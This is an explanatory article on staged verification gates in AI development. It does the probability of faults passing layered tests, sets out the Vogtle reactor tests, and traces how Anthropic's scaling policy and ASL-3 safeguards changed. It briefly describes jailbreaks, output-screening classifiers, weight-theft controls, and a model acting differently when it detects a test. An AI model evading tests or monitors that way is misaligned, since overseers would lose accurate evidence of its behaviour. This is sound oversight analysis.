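# Staged verification gates in AI development: tests that must be passed before a system is deployed or its abilities are claimed

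## What a staged gate is and how it can fail

A staged verification gate is a rule that forbids the next step in building or using a system until named parts of that system have passed their tests. Such rules make sense where a fault found late does much more harm than one found early. Nuclear regulators, for instance, require tests of a reactor's components before the operator may load fuel. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have written gates for their own work, and some governments now require them to publish those rules. The gates differ widely in what they test and in what a failed test stops. A system that passes every gate can still be faulty, and a few short calculations show how often to expect this.

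A gate can hold back at least six steps in AI development. A developer can delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. It can also delay reinforcement learning (RL), the later training that rewards a model for successful outputs or actions, and internal deployment, the use of the model by the developer's own staff and systems. It can withhold the model from outside evaluators, who test models or review safety evidence, until the model passes in-house checks, because testing a powerful model already involves using it. It can also delay public release and capacity claims, which are public statements of what a system can do, such as benchmark scores. A premature claim doesn't release anything dangerous, but customers, investors and regulators may act on it.

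A gate only at release leaves the earlier steps unchecked. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of company practices, notes that a high-risk model can do harm before release if it is leaked, stolen or used internally.

### The parts of a gate

Whoever writes a gate must decide eight things: which component to test, what claim about it the test should support, what the test consists of, what result counts as a pass, who judges the result, which step is blocked until the test is passed, which later changes would invalidate the result, and who may override the gate. In an AI system, the component could be the model itself, its training to refuse dangerous requests, a monitor that screens its answers, the harness (the software that feeds the model its tasks and manages its memory and tools), or the security around the model's weights (the stored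 numbers that a thief could copy and run).

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a commercial release gate for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. If an agent passes at least 95% of a set of simulated tasks, the gate allows deployment. If it passes between 80% and 95%, an authorised human operator has to review the case first, and below 80% the gate blocks deployment. The infrastructure runs the check so that application code cannot bypass it. The check applies only in production, so developers can still run a failing agent in their development environment. The pass criterion (the result, fixed before the test, that counts as passing) still rests on a judgement that failing one simulated task in twenty is acceptable.

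The UK government's catalogue recommends criteria specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also lists events that could warrant a fresh assessment, such as fine-tuning (further training on new material) and access to new tools. If a system isn't reassessed after such a change, its earlier pass may no longer describe it accurately.

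An override is a decision to proceed even though the system has not passed, or to change the criterion once the result is known. Some gates have rules for who may override them and what that person must disclose. Without such rules, whoever controls the next step can still override the gate.

### The if-then commitment

The idea reached AI policy in 2023 and 2024 as the "if-then commitment". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it, explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. The primer's main example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail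 to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

Testing for that capability directly would mean giving the model to amateurs and seeing whether they produced a weapon. Evaluators set easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be much use as an adviser, so a low score supports the claim of safety, provided the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. Other prompts, tools or training might bring out more. A high score is much less informative. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it announced changes to its own policy. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not establish that the risk is high. Developers can reduce the problem with a buffer, a criterion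 that requires safeguards when the tests suggest that the capability is near.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this general kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and introduced the concept in 2023. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

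The if-then form was still widely used at that date. In the policies that METR quotes, OpenAI and Amazon require safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, and Meta commits to stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk. Anthropic had built its own policy on the form, but in February 2026 it moved away from it to a mixture of company plans, industry-wide recommendations and nonbinding public goals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, recalls that even METR's original 2023 proposal included an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer could continue if it thought the risk from its competitors was unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, but it had to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

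### Several tests for one fault

Suppose that three gates test for the same fault, each misses it 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that the fault gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. This is why defence in depth, the practice of stacking protections so that one can fail without disaster, is attractive. Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme case in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten will fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add no protection.

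Most real cases must lie somewhere between. If 10% of faults are of a kind that none of the three gates can detect, and each gate still misses 20% of the rest, the share that gets through all three is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%, thirteen times the earlier figure. Part of the increase arises because each gate now misses 28% of all faults, but even if each gate's overall miss rate were held at 20%, 10.1% of faults would still get through. Adding more gates of the same sort could not push the figure below 10%.

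The general rule, for any two tests, is

P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average miss rates and the covariance measures how far the two tests find the same cases hard. With two of the gates just described, the product is 7.8%, the covariance adds 5.8 percentage points, and 13.6% of faults pass both. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same formula to an AI model that writes software and another that checks it, and proposes a way to measure the dependence. One plants known flaws that did not come from the builder, records how often the checker misses them, and compares that with its miss rate on the builder's own flaws. A ratio of one means independence. Anything above one means that the checker shares some of the builder's blind spots.

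There is good experimental evidence that working separately does not guarantee independent errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on twenty-seven programs for a simplified missile-defence system, which students at two universities wrote separately from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of them, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. Roughly half of the faults they found involved more than one program. One explanation they considered is that compilers and tests catch ordinary slips, while shared misconceptions survive. If so, testing raises the proportion of shared faults among those that remain.

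Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools and three programming languages to produce 48 programs that passed an initial screen. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different. Even among the 158 pairs of programs that came from different tools and both had some failures, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

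These results are about programs, and applying them to tests is an analogy. Ghanem labels as a hypothesis the claim that builder, defender and tester fail together when all three come from one model. The analogy still seems reasonable to me, and it needs no special assumption about AI, because people and models with similar training find similar things hard. It also casts doubt on the common remedy of giving the second test to another organisation. IEEE 1012, a standard for software verification, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two organisations can meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model for their checks. Small variations in working conditions are also unlikely to help, if Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) are right that minor differences in the development environment do little to reduce the faults behind correlated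 failures. A different kind of test, such as a mathematical proof or a fixed rule-based check, is more likely to help, but only with the faults it covers.

Overlapping tests are still useful. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Most of the gain came from outvoting the occasional very bad program, which is a large part of what a second check is for.

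### One test for each part

In many other gates, each test examines a different component. Suppose a system has ten components, each with a 5% chance of being faulty, and each component's test misses 20% of faults and never fails a sound component. Before testing, the system has a 40% chance of containing at least one faulty component. A component passes its test with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96, so one that has passed is sound with probability 0.95 / 0.96. If all ten pass, the chance that all are sound is (0.95 / 0.96)¹⁰, or about 90%. A system that passes every test therefore still has about a 10% chance of containing a faulty component.

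Each of the ten tests checks a different component, so none can catch a fault that another missed, and ten passes are not necessarily stronger evidence than three. With a hundred components of the same quality, a system that passed every test would have about a 65% chance of containing a hidden fault. To bring the ten-component figure down to 1%, each test could miss no more than about 2% of faults. Adding a second, independent test of every component would bring it down to roughly 2%, but would take twenty tests in total.

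Shared blind spots do much less damage when each test checks a different part. If a common cause made all ten tests miss everything 20% of the time and left them perfect otherwise, the chance of a hidden fault would rise only from 10% to about 12%. With three tests for one fault, the same cause would raise the share of missed faults from 0.8% to 20%. The first concern with overlapping tests is therefore what they have in common, but with one test per part, it is more important to check how good each test is and whether any part has no test.

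The risk added by an override also depends on what the tests cover. If a developer skips one of three independent tests for the same fault, the chance that the fault escapes rises from 0.8% to 4%. If it skips one of the ten component tests, the chance of a faulty part in the system rises from about 10% to 13.5%, and nearly all of the increase comes from the untested component.

### Retests, short tests and combinations

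All of these figures assume one attempt at each test. Suppose instead that a developer may retry a failed test, with nothing changed, until the component passes. If the test misses a fault 20% of the time and the tries are independent, a faulty component has a 49% chance of passing within three tries (1 − 0.8³) and an 89% chance within ten.

The same AI model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of AI agents that must follow company policies, a low-cost model succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts, but its success rate was only 8.0% when it had to succeed on all five attempts. Such a model is much more likely to pass a gate that requires one success in five runs than one that requires five. The criterion therefore has to state how many attempts count, and the published result should include the failed ones.

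Retesting after a genuine repair is different, and is often the main purpose of a gate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes regulation in stages, in which a regulator could respond to an unsatisfactory result by requiring more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Further training changes the component, so the earlier failure no longer describes it, but the model may also memorize the test during that training. A held-out test set, which is kept from the developer and out of the training data, guards against a model passing from memory.

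Short tests weaken a gate even when nobody repeats them. If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. For 200 trials, the bound is 1.5%.

Both programming experiments used a gate of exactly this size, requiring every program to pass 200 random cases before it could enter the main trial. One of the programs that passed in the Knight and Leveson experiment failed on 9,656 of a million inputs. The worst of the 48 AI-written programs failed on 10,469, a rate of about 1.05%, which is well within the bound. A program with that failure rate passes a 200-case gate about one time in eight. The gate worked as designed, but its criterion was too weak to exclude such a program.

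By this bound, showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that assuming several versions fail independently does not solve the problem. The bound also assumes that the test cases resemble real use. In red teaming, a common test of AI safeguards, a team tries to elicit dangerous behaviour and certifies the safeguards only if it cannot. A hundred failed attacks are weak evidence of safety against an attacker who has thought of something the team did not try, and 3/n is then too optimistic.

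Finally, a fault may arise from the way components work together. Knight and Leveson noted that many faults in large modular systems occur in the connections between components, and gave this as one reason for limiting their conclusions to small pieces of software. Ten components form 45 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of a fault that appears only when the two work together, the assembled system has a 36% chance of at least one such fault, even if every component works perfectly on its own. The UK government's catalogue raises the same concern about models combined with other models or tools, whoever made them. Only a test of the assembled system can find these faults, and its result no longer applies once someone attaches a new tool.

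### The cost of stopping sound systems

Real tests sometimes stop systems that deserve to pass, which the discussion so far has left out. If three gates each wrongly stop a sound system 5% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With ten such gates, the chance is about 40%. Adding gates therefore makes it more likely that a sound system is stopped, even when each gate looks accurate by itself. A stricter pass criterion usually has the same effect, though it also lowers the miss rate.

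*Reason Less, Verify More* provides a rare measurement of both the benefits and the harms of automatic rules that block an agent's actions while it works. One rule blocked 161 actions, all correctly. Another required the agent to look up a record before changing it, and 20 of its 90 blocks were wrong. With a frontier model (one of the most generally capable models of its time), the success rate on tasks where some rule intervened still doubled, from 33.3% to 66.7%, though the agent did worse than before on three of those tasks. The paper recommends auditing the rules separately for each policy and each model, since a set tuned on one model may block too much on another.

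For a whole company, a false stop delays a product, and the people affected have reasons to question the test. Karnofsky argues that burdensome requirements with modest safety benefits lead staff to satisfy only the letter of a rule and provoke a backlash against safety work in general. He grants that people who want rigid rules also have a fair worry, because flexible rules leave more room for motivated reasoning. Much of this conflict depends on when a developer first considers false stops. A developer can estimate its false-stop rate before testing and take it into account when setting the criterion. Otherwise, it has to decide whether the test was wrong after a failure, when it has the strongest motive to conclude that it was.

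## Two reactors at Vogtle: every component tested before fuel and full power

The builders of two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant near Waynesboro, Georgia, knew the pass criteria years before they ran most of the tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed Units 3 and 4 under Part 52 of its regulations, which combines permission to build and permission to operate in a single licence. This settles the design before the builder spends most of the money, but the builder might then depart from what the NRC approved, which the tests are meant to detect. The operator, Southern Nuclear, applied in March 2008, and the NRC took just under 48 months to decide, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone*.

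### The list in the licence

Each combined licence contains a list of "inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria", or ITAAC. By law, meeting these criteria must be necessary and sufficient for reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, in line with the licence and the NRC's rules. Unit 3 originally had 875 items, according to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*, in which the agency's staff justified letting the unit start. Of these, 819 came from the standard design document for the AP1000, the Westinghouse reactor used at Vogtle, and 56 were specific to the site. Unit 4 originally had 869 items, according to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4*.

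When Southern Nuclear completed an item, it sent the NRC a closure notice explaining what it had done and why the result met the criterion. NRC staff reviewed every notice and did not accept a bare statement that the plant had passed. These reviews covered only the explanations. To check the hardware, the NRC selected about 37% of Unit 3's items for inspection, favouring those where an inspection would give the most assurance.

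A sample of this size is much more likely to catch a bad practice that affects several items than a single mistake. If the NRC had chosen items at random, it would have missed a fault in a single item 63% of the time. It would have missed a bad practice that caused faults in five items only about 10% of the time (0.63⁵), provided that the inspectors recognised the faults. The staff used the sample in roughly this way, as evidence that Southern Nuclear's own checks worked.

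A closed item could also reopen. Southern Nuclear had to notify the NRC again if any of five conditions arose, including a material error in the original notice or an engineering change that affected the result, and show that the plant still met the criterion. This could require repeating the test. The company sent such notices for three items at Unit 3 and four at Unit 4.

Section 52.103 of the eCFR, *Operation under a combined license*, requires the NRC to announce the intended operation at least 180 days before the scheduled fuel loading. Anyone whose interests the plant may affect then has 60 days to request a hearing. The request must make an initial showing that the plant has not met, or will not meet, a particular criterion, and that the consequences would undermine adequate protection of the public. If the Commission grants a hearing, it can allow operation in the meantime only if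 it finds that the public would be adequately protected.

Under paragraph (g) of the same section, the licensee may not load fuel or otherwise operate the reactor until the Commission finds that the reactor meets every acceptance criterion. A plant that had met 397 of 398 criteria would have to wait. The Commission delegated this finding to its staff in 2013. They made it for Unit 3 on 3 August 2022, as the NRC (2022) announced in the Federal Register. The NRC (2023) authorised fuel loading at Unit 4 on 28 July 2023.

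By then the lists had shrunk to 398 items for Unit 3 and 364 for Unit 4. Much of the reduction came from licence amendments that merged items and removed duplicates, but some amendments changed the tests themselves. The NRC's *RNS Pump Testing ITAAC Changes* (2019) altered an item on pumps, and the NRC's *Removal of the Preoperational Passive Residual Heat Removal Heat Exchanger Natural Circulation Test* removed a test. Amendments can drop a test that would delay a sound plant for no good reason, but they could also be used to let through a plant that had failed, which would make them overrides. The main protection against this is that the NRC must approve each amendment and publish a notice of it.

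### One item: the distance between cables

Item 802 on Unit 3's list concerns electrical cables. The reactor's protection system has four sets of equipment, called divisions, so that one can fail without disabling the rest. This works only if the divisions fail independently. An electrical fault that spread between neighbouring cables could make several fail together, a physical example of correlated errors.

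The closure notice for this item, *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC 3.3.00.07d.ii.c* (Coleman, 2022), begins with the design commitment that safety-related cables must be physically separate from cables of other divisions and from ordinary cables. The licence requires an inspection of the installed raceways, which are the trays and conduits that carry the cables. This item covers one part of the auxiliary building, and other items cover the remaining areas.

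To meet the acceptance criterion, each raceway must satisfy one of seven permitted arrangements. In the most general case, the distance must be at least 5 feet vertically and 3 feet horizontally. For instrument cables and thinner low-voltage power cables, 12 inches vertically and 6 inches horizontally are enough. Two enclosed raceways may be as little as one inch apart in both directions. Two people measuring the same raceway should reach the same verdict, which is the property that the UK government's catalogue recommends for AI criteria.

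The distances were public well before the inspection. Southern Nuclear's *Completion Plan for Uncompleted ITAAC 3.3.00.07d.ii.b*, a 2018 document about the same requirement in another part of the building, lists the same seven arrangements. The measurements, however, are in a separate cable report, which Southern Nuclear kept available for NRC inspectors but did not attach to the notice. An outsider can therefore read the criterion, the method and the conclusion, but cannot check the conclusion against the measurements.

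### The cable errors of 2020 and 2021

Southern Nuclear sent that notice on 17 June 2022. Eighteen months earlier, many of the plant's cables were too close together. According to the NRC's special inspection report, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021), the company's staff filed 57 reports of inadequate separation in November and December 2020. The company then investigated and found about 600 discrepancies in 22 systems. Its quality-control inspectors had approved 26 of the work packages involved, some as early as 2019, without noticing the errors. The company attributed this to a culture across the construction organisation in which people neither followed nor enforced the standards.

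On 20 April 2021, NRC inspectors found a related fault inside the switchgear cabinets. Workers had tied safety cables to ordinary ones where the specification required an inch of space. Southern Nuclear then examined all sixteen cabinets that trip the reactor and its coolant pumps, and found separation faults in every one. Because the faults affected all four divisions, the NRC treated them as a potential common-mode failure, in which one event disables equipment that is supposed to be redundant.

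None of the ITAAC covered the fault in the cabinets. The NRC also criticised Southern Nuclear's first search for similar errors for focusing too narrowly on cable separation that the ITAAC did cover. Any gate with a published list has this serious weakness, because a company has good reason to look hardest at the items that can block approval. The NRC still cited the company under general quality-assurance rules, which apply to safety-related work whether or not an ITAAC covers it.

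In November 2021, the NRC (2021) finalised two findings, one about the company's failure to identify and correct the errors and one about the cabinets. It rated both "white", the second-lowest of four levels, and repeated that it would not authorise fuel loading until the unit met the standards in its licence. Its inspectors made 121 findings during the construction of Unit 3, and only these two were above the lowest level. The NRC closed both after a follow-up inspection in March 2022.

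The errors delayed the project by months. Officials quoted by S&P Global (2021) put the correction work at thousands of hours, and the schedule had already slipped by several months when the special inspection began. ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays* reports that Georgia Power, one of the plant's owners, announced a further delay of several months for the new units just as the preliminary findings came out.

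The repairs also appear to have changed how the company tested item 802. The 2018 plan described inspections of the installation work. The 2022 notice adds a separate inspection of each room after its raceways were complete, as Southern Nuclear had told the special inspection team it would do. The notice reports that no relevant ITAAC findings exist and does not mention the earlier errors, which are described in the NRC's inspection reports.

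### From fuel to full power

The finding under section 52.103(g) allowed Southern Nuclear to load fuel, but nobody can test whether a reactor produces its rated output, about 1,100 megawatts of electricity per unit at Vogtle, until it has fuel. The licences therefore set further conditions for the stages of start-up. These covered pre-operational tests, fuel loading and the tests before the chain reaction starts, the first self-sustaining reaction and operation at low power, and finally power ascension, in which the operators test the plant as they raise the power. A later NRC amendment lists these conditions as completed and removes them.

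Southern Company's *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches 100 percent energy output for the first time*, a statement by Southern Nuclear's parent company, describes full-power tests of the assembled system, covering the reactor, its control systems and the operation of the plant as a whole. Besides reaching 100 percent output, the unit had to pass all its start-up tests and be available for reliable dispatch before it could enter commercial operation. Reliable dispatch means that the grid can count on the unit's power when needed.

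Power ascension is therefore a gate on claims about the plant's capacity. The company could truthfully announce that the reactor had reached full power before it had shown that the plant was ready to deliver that power in normal service. An AI developer could likewise distinguish a model's best benchmark run from the performance a customer should expect.

On 28 July 2023, Southern Nuclear reported in *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension Tests* (2023) that it had completed the tests for Unit 3. The NRC received the company's notice for Unit 4 on 26 April 2024, according to the agency's *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4* (2024). Each unit entered commercial operation three days after its notice, Unit 3 on 31 July 2023 and Unit 4 on 29 April 2024.

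The company had more control over these gates than over the one before fuel. Its own engineers gathered and evaluated the data. World Nuclear News' *First new Vogtle unit closing in on October fuel load* quotes Southern Company's chief executive, Thomas Fanning, explaining in 2022 that once the NRC had made its finding, the company would need no further findings to load fuel or begin the start-up sequence. That arrangement seems tolerable, particularly for the output claim, because electricity is easy to meter and a shortfall would soon show.

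### What the gates cost

Southern Nuclear declared all of Unit 3's items complete on 29 July 2022, and the NRC made its finding, the last step before fuel, five days later. The same step took eight days at Unit 4. NRC staff could move this fast because they had reviewed the closure notices as they arrived during construction.

Start-up took longer, with just under twelve months between the finding and the end of the power-ascension tests at Unit 3, and about nine months at Unit 4. Those periods include fuel loading, ordinary start-up work and any repairs, so they are upper limits on the time the tests added.

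The cost that the ITAAC added during construction is harder to estimate. Accounts of the cable repairs do not list a separate cost for the testing, and most of the rework should count as a cost of bad installation, which the gate required the company to pay before loading fuel. The project also had delays unrelated to tests, notably after Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, so it would be a mistake to blame Vogtle's long construction on testing every component.

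### How far the comparison with AI goes

Vogtle's procedure would be easier to transfer to AI than its criteria. An AI developer could publish its criteria in advance, file a notice for each one, define which changes reopen a test, and admit inspectors who may look beyond the published criteria. It would have much more trouble writing criteria as specific as "5 feet vertically and 3 feet horizontally".

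One reason is that a reactor has a fixed design. Because Vogtle's reactors share the AP1000 design with those at Sanmen and Haiyang, the NRC credited Vogtle with three sets of tests that Chinese operators had carried out there, and Southern Nuclear did not have to repeat them. A newly trained AI model has new weights, and tests of the previous model do not establish how the new one behaves. Nobody specified what each part of the network should do either, so an inspector has no specification to check it against. The comparison with reactors works better for the parts around the model. Monitors, access controls and the security of the weights all have specifications, and a developer could test them item by item.

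Engineers also know a great deal about how reactors fail. The cable distances follow an industry standard from 1981. NRC inspectors faulted Southern Nuclear's investigation for overlooking a 1985 notice about similar errors at American plants and a case that came to light in Japan in 2015. AI developers have only a few years of experience with models of this kind, and new abilities can bring new ways to fail. Unlike a cable, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

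The most important difference may be when the danger begins. Throughout the cable affair, the NRC could reassure the public that there was no nuclear fuel in the reactor. The serious danger at a nuclear plant begins when fuel is loaded, so the regulator can put its main gate just before that step. An AI model has no such obvious starting point, since it can do harm before release. Anyone who proposes to license AI models the way regulators license aircraft therefore has to decide which step is equivalent to loading fuel.

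## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: safeguards tied to capability levels

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised to have "containment measures" in place before it trained a dangerous model further, because someone could steal the model's weights. The policy also required separate measures before deployment, which included use by Anthropic's own staff. It covered only catastrophes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic had revised it eight times by mid-November 2026.

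### The design of 2023

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet useful to an attacker. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Only self-replication had a numerical criterion, a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined.

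Before training an ASL-3 model further, the company had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before the company could deploy the model, world-class experts had to spend at least dozens of hours per topic trying to get dangerous help from it, and fail. These experts attacked the system as users would meet it, with every protection switched on. When testing for ASL-3 abilities, however, the company had to disregard the model's training to refuse, because a thief could remove that training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

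Anthropic planned to test for ASL-3 abilities every time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without improved methods. The tests were also meant to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that danger point were 6 units, the tests would trigger at 1 unit. A model just below 1 unit would pass and could grow to just below 4 units before the next test. It would then be well past the trigger but would have to grow by another 50% to become dangerous, so training could continue while staff ran the tests.

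If a model triggered the tests and the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the tests had been too cautious, it had to write new ones and amend the policy with its board's approval before resuming training. This amounted to an override governed by rules, since Anthropic could change the criterion after seeing a result. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them.

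Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government's interest in such policies, calls the promise to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Around the time of the UK's AI safety summit, Anthropic also argued that missing the policy's deadlines should directly affect a company's ability to keep training models and ship products on time.

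After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it answer several times and keeping the best answer. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company admitted that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but the other two lapses made low scores weaker evidence of safety. In October 2024, the company lengthened the test interval to six months, to avoid rushed work, and replaced the numerical buffer with informal forecasts.

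### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic could not define all its levels in 2023 because nobody had built the models they would describe. It promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", meaning that it would define the ASL-4 abilities and write tests for their warning signs before training a model beyond the point where the ASL-3 tests triggered. This gate on the policy itself was meant to ensure that Anthropic never had a model at one level without a way to detect the next.

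Two revisions changed this promise. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It made "ASL" a name for a set of safeguards and introduced capability thresholds that determine when a model needs them. Anthropic still promised to add thresholds for ASL-4 and, before deploying any model past the ASL-3 thresholds, to assess it against the ASL-4 ones. But it no longer fixed its tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them that way. Instead, it would make a written case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

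On 31 March 2025, Anthropic explicitly dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests. Its reason, given in the changelog to version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, was that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same revision added higher thresholds, including CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), which covered a model that could help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class state bioweapons programme.

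Seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The same day, Obsolete's article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had released the model without defining ASL-4, which it had promised to do. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, saying that the board must approve each change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also included warning-sign tests, which the policy still lacked.

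Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break a rule in force when it released Opus 4, because it had already withdrawn the promise through its own procedure and recorded the decision in the changelog. The notice was easy to miss, though, because the summary on Anthropic's web page of past versions mentions the new promise to reconsider the thresholds but not the end of the old one. The model's system card, a document about its testing and safety, says that Opus 4's training data included public web pages as of March 2025, the month of the withdrawal. Anthropic therefore seems to have dropped the promise at about the time it would have begun to matter.

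With a threshold for ASL-4, Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 fell short of it, and it announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards. But without tests fixed in advance, outsiders could not know what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. At Vogtle, by contrast, changes to the criteria needed the NRC's approval.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

In its announcement on 22 May 2025, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 protections, though some evidence suggested that it did. According to Obsolete, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. He said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu. Anthropic released a second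 model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ASL-2 standard on the same day.

Anthropic acted without settling the question because version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, allowed it to deploy a model under ASL-2 only if it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the thresholds. Otherwise, it had to treat the model as though it had crossed one. This rule suits tests in which a high score proves little, since any doubt leads to more protection.

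The rule was also practical because the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started work on them in anticipation of future models, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Without them, Anthropic would have had to respond to the same doubt by delaying the release or finding interim measures that gave equal assurance. A false alarm meant some extra safeguards and some wrongly blocked requests, which is much less disruptive than a halted release. Anthropic could also return the model to ASL-2 if later tests showed that it did not need the extra safeguards.

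The safeguards on use focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, screened users' requests and the model's answers in real time. More powerful classifiers searched the records afterwards for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's protections. Anthropic also paid rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new ones. It exempted some users from the classifiers after checking their organisations and information security by hand.

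Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights. One required two people to authorise certain kinds of access. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, giving the company more chance to notice.

The criterion for adequate safeguards was much less exact than the list of measures. The 2023 policy required that the experts be unable to extract seriously dangerous help. Version 2.0 required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to extract such help consistently. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to set a number of hours or a pass mark, because a sensible pass mark depends on other things, such as how quickly the company can respond to a jailbreak. This is fair for layered defences, since a weak classifier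 matters less if someone soon notices the failure. But without a fixed standard, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, had to judge whether the safeguards as a whole were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Trust before going ahead, but did not need their consent.

Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days before the release. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop any sophisticated insiders, whereas earlier versions had excluded only those working for a state. The company argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users with a universal jailbreak, and that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. This is plausible, but a few capable employees could still be enough for one theft. The timing also makes it hard to rule out that the company fitted the standard to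 the security it had already achieved.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

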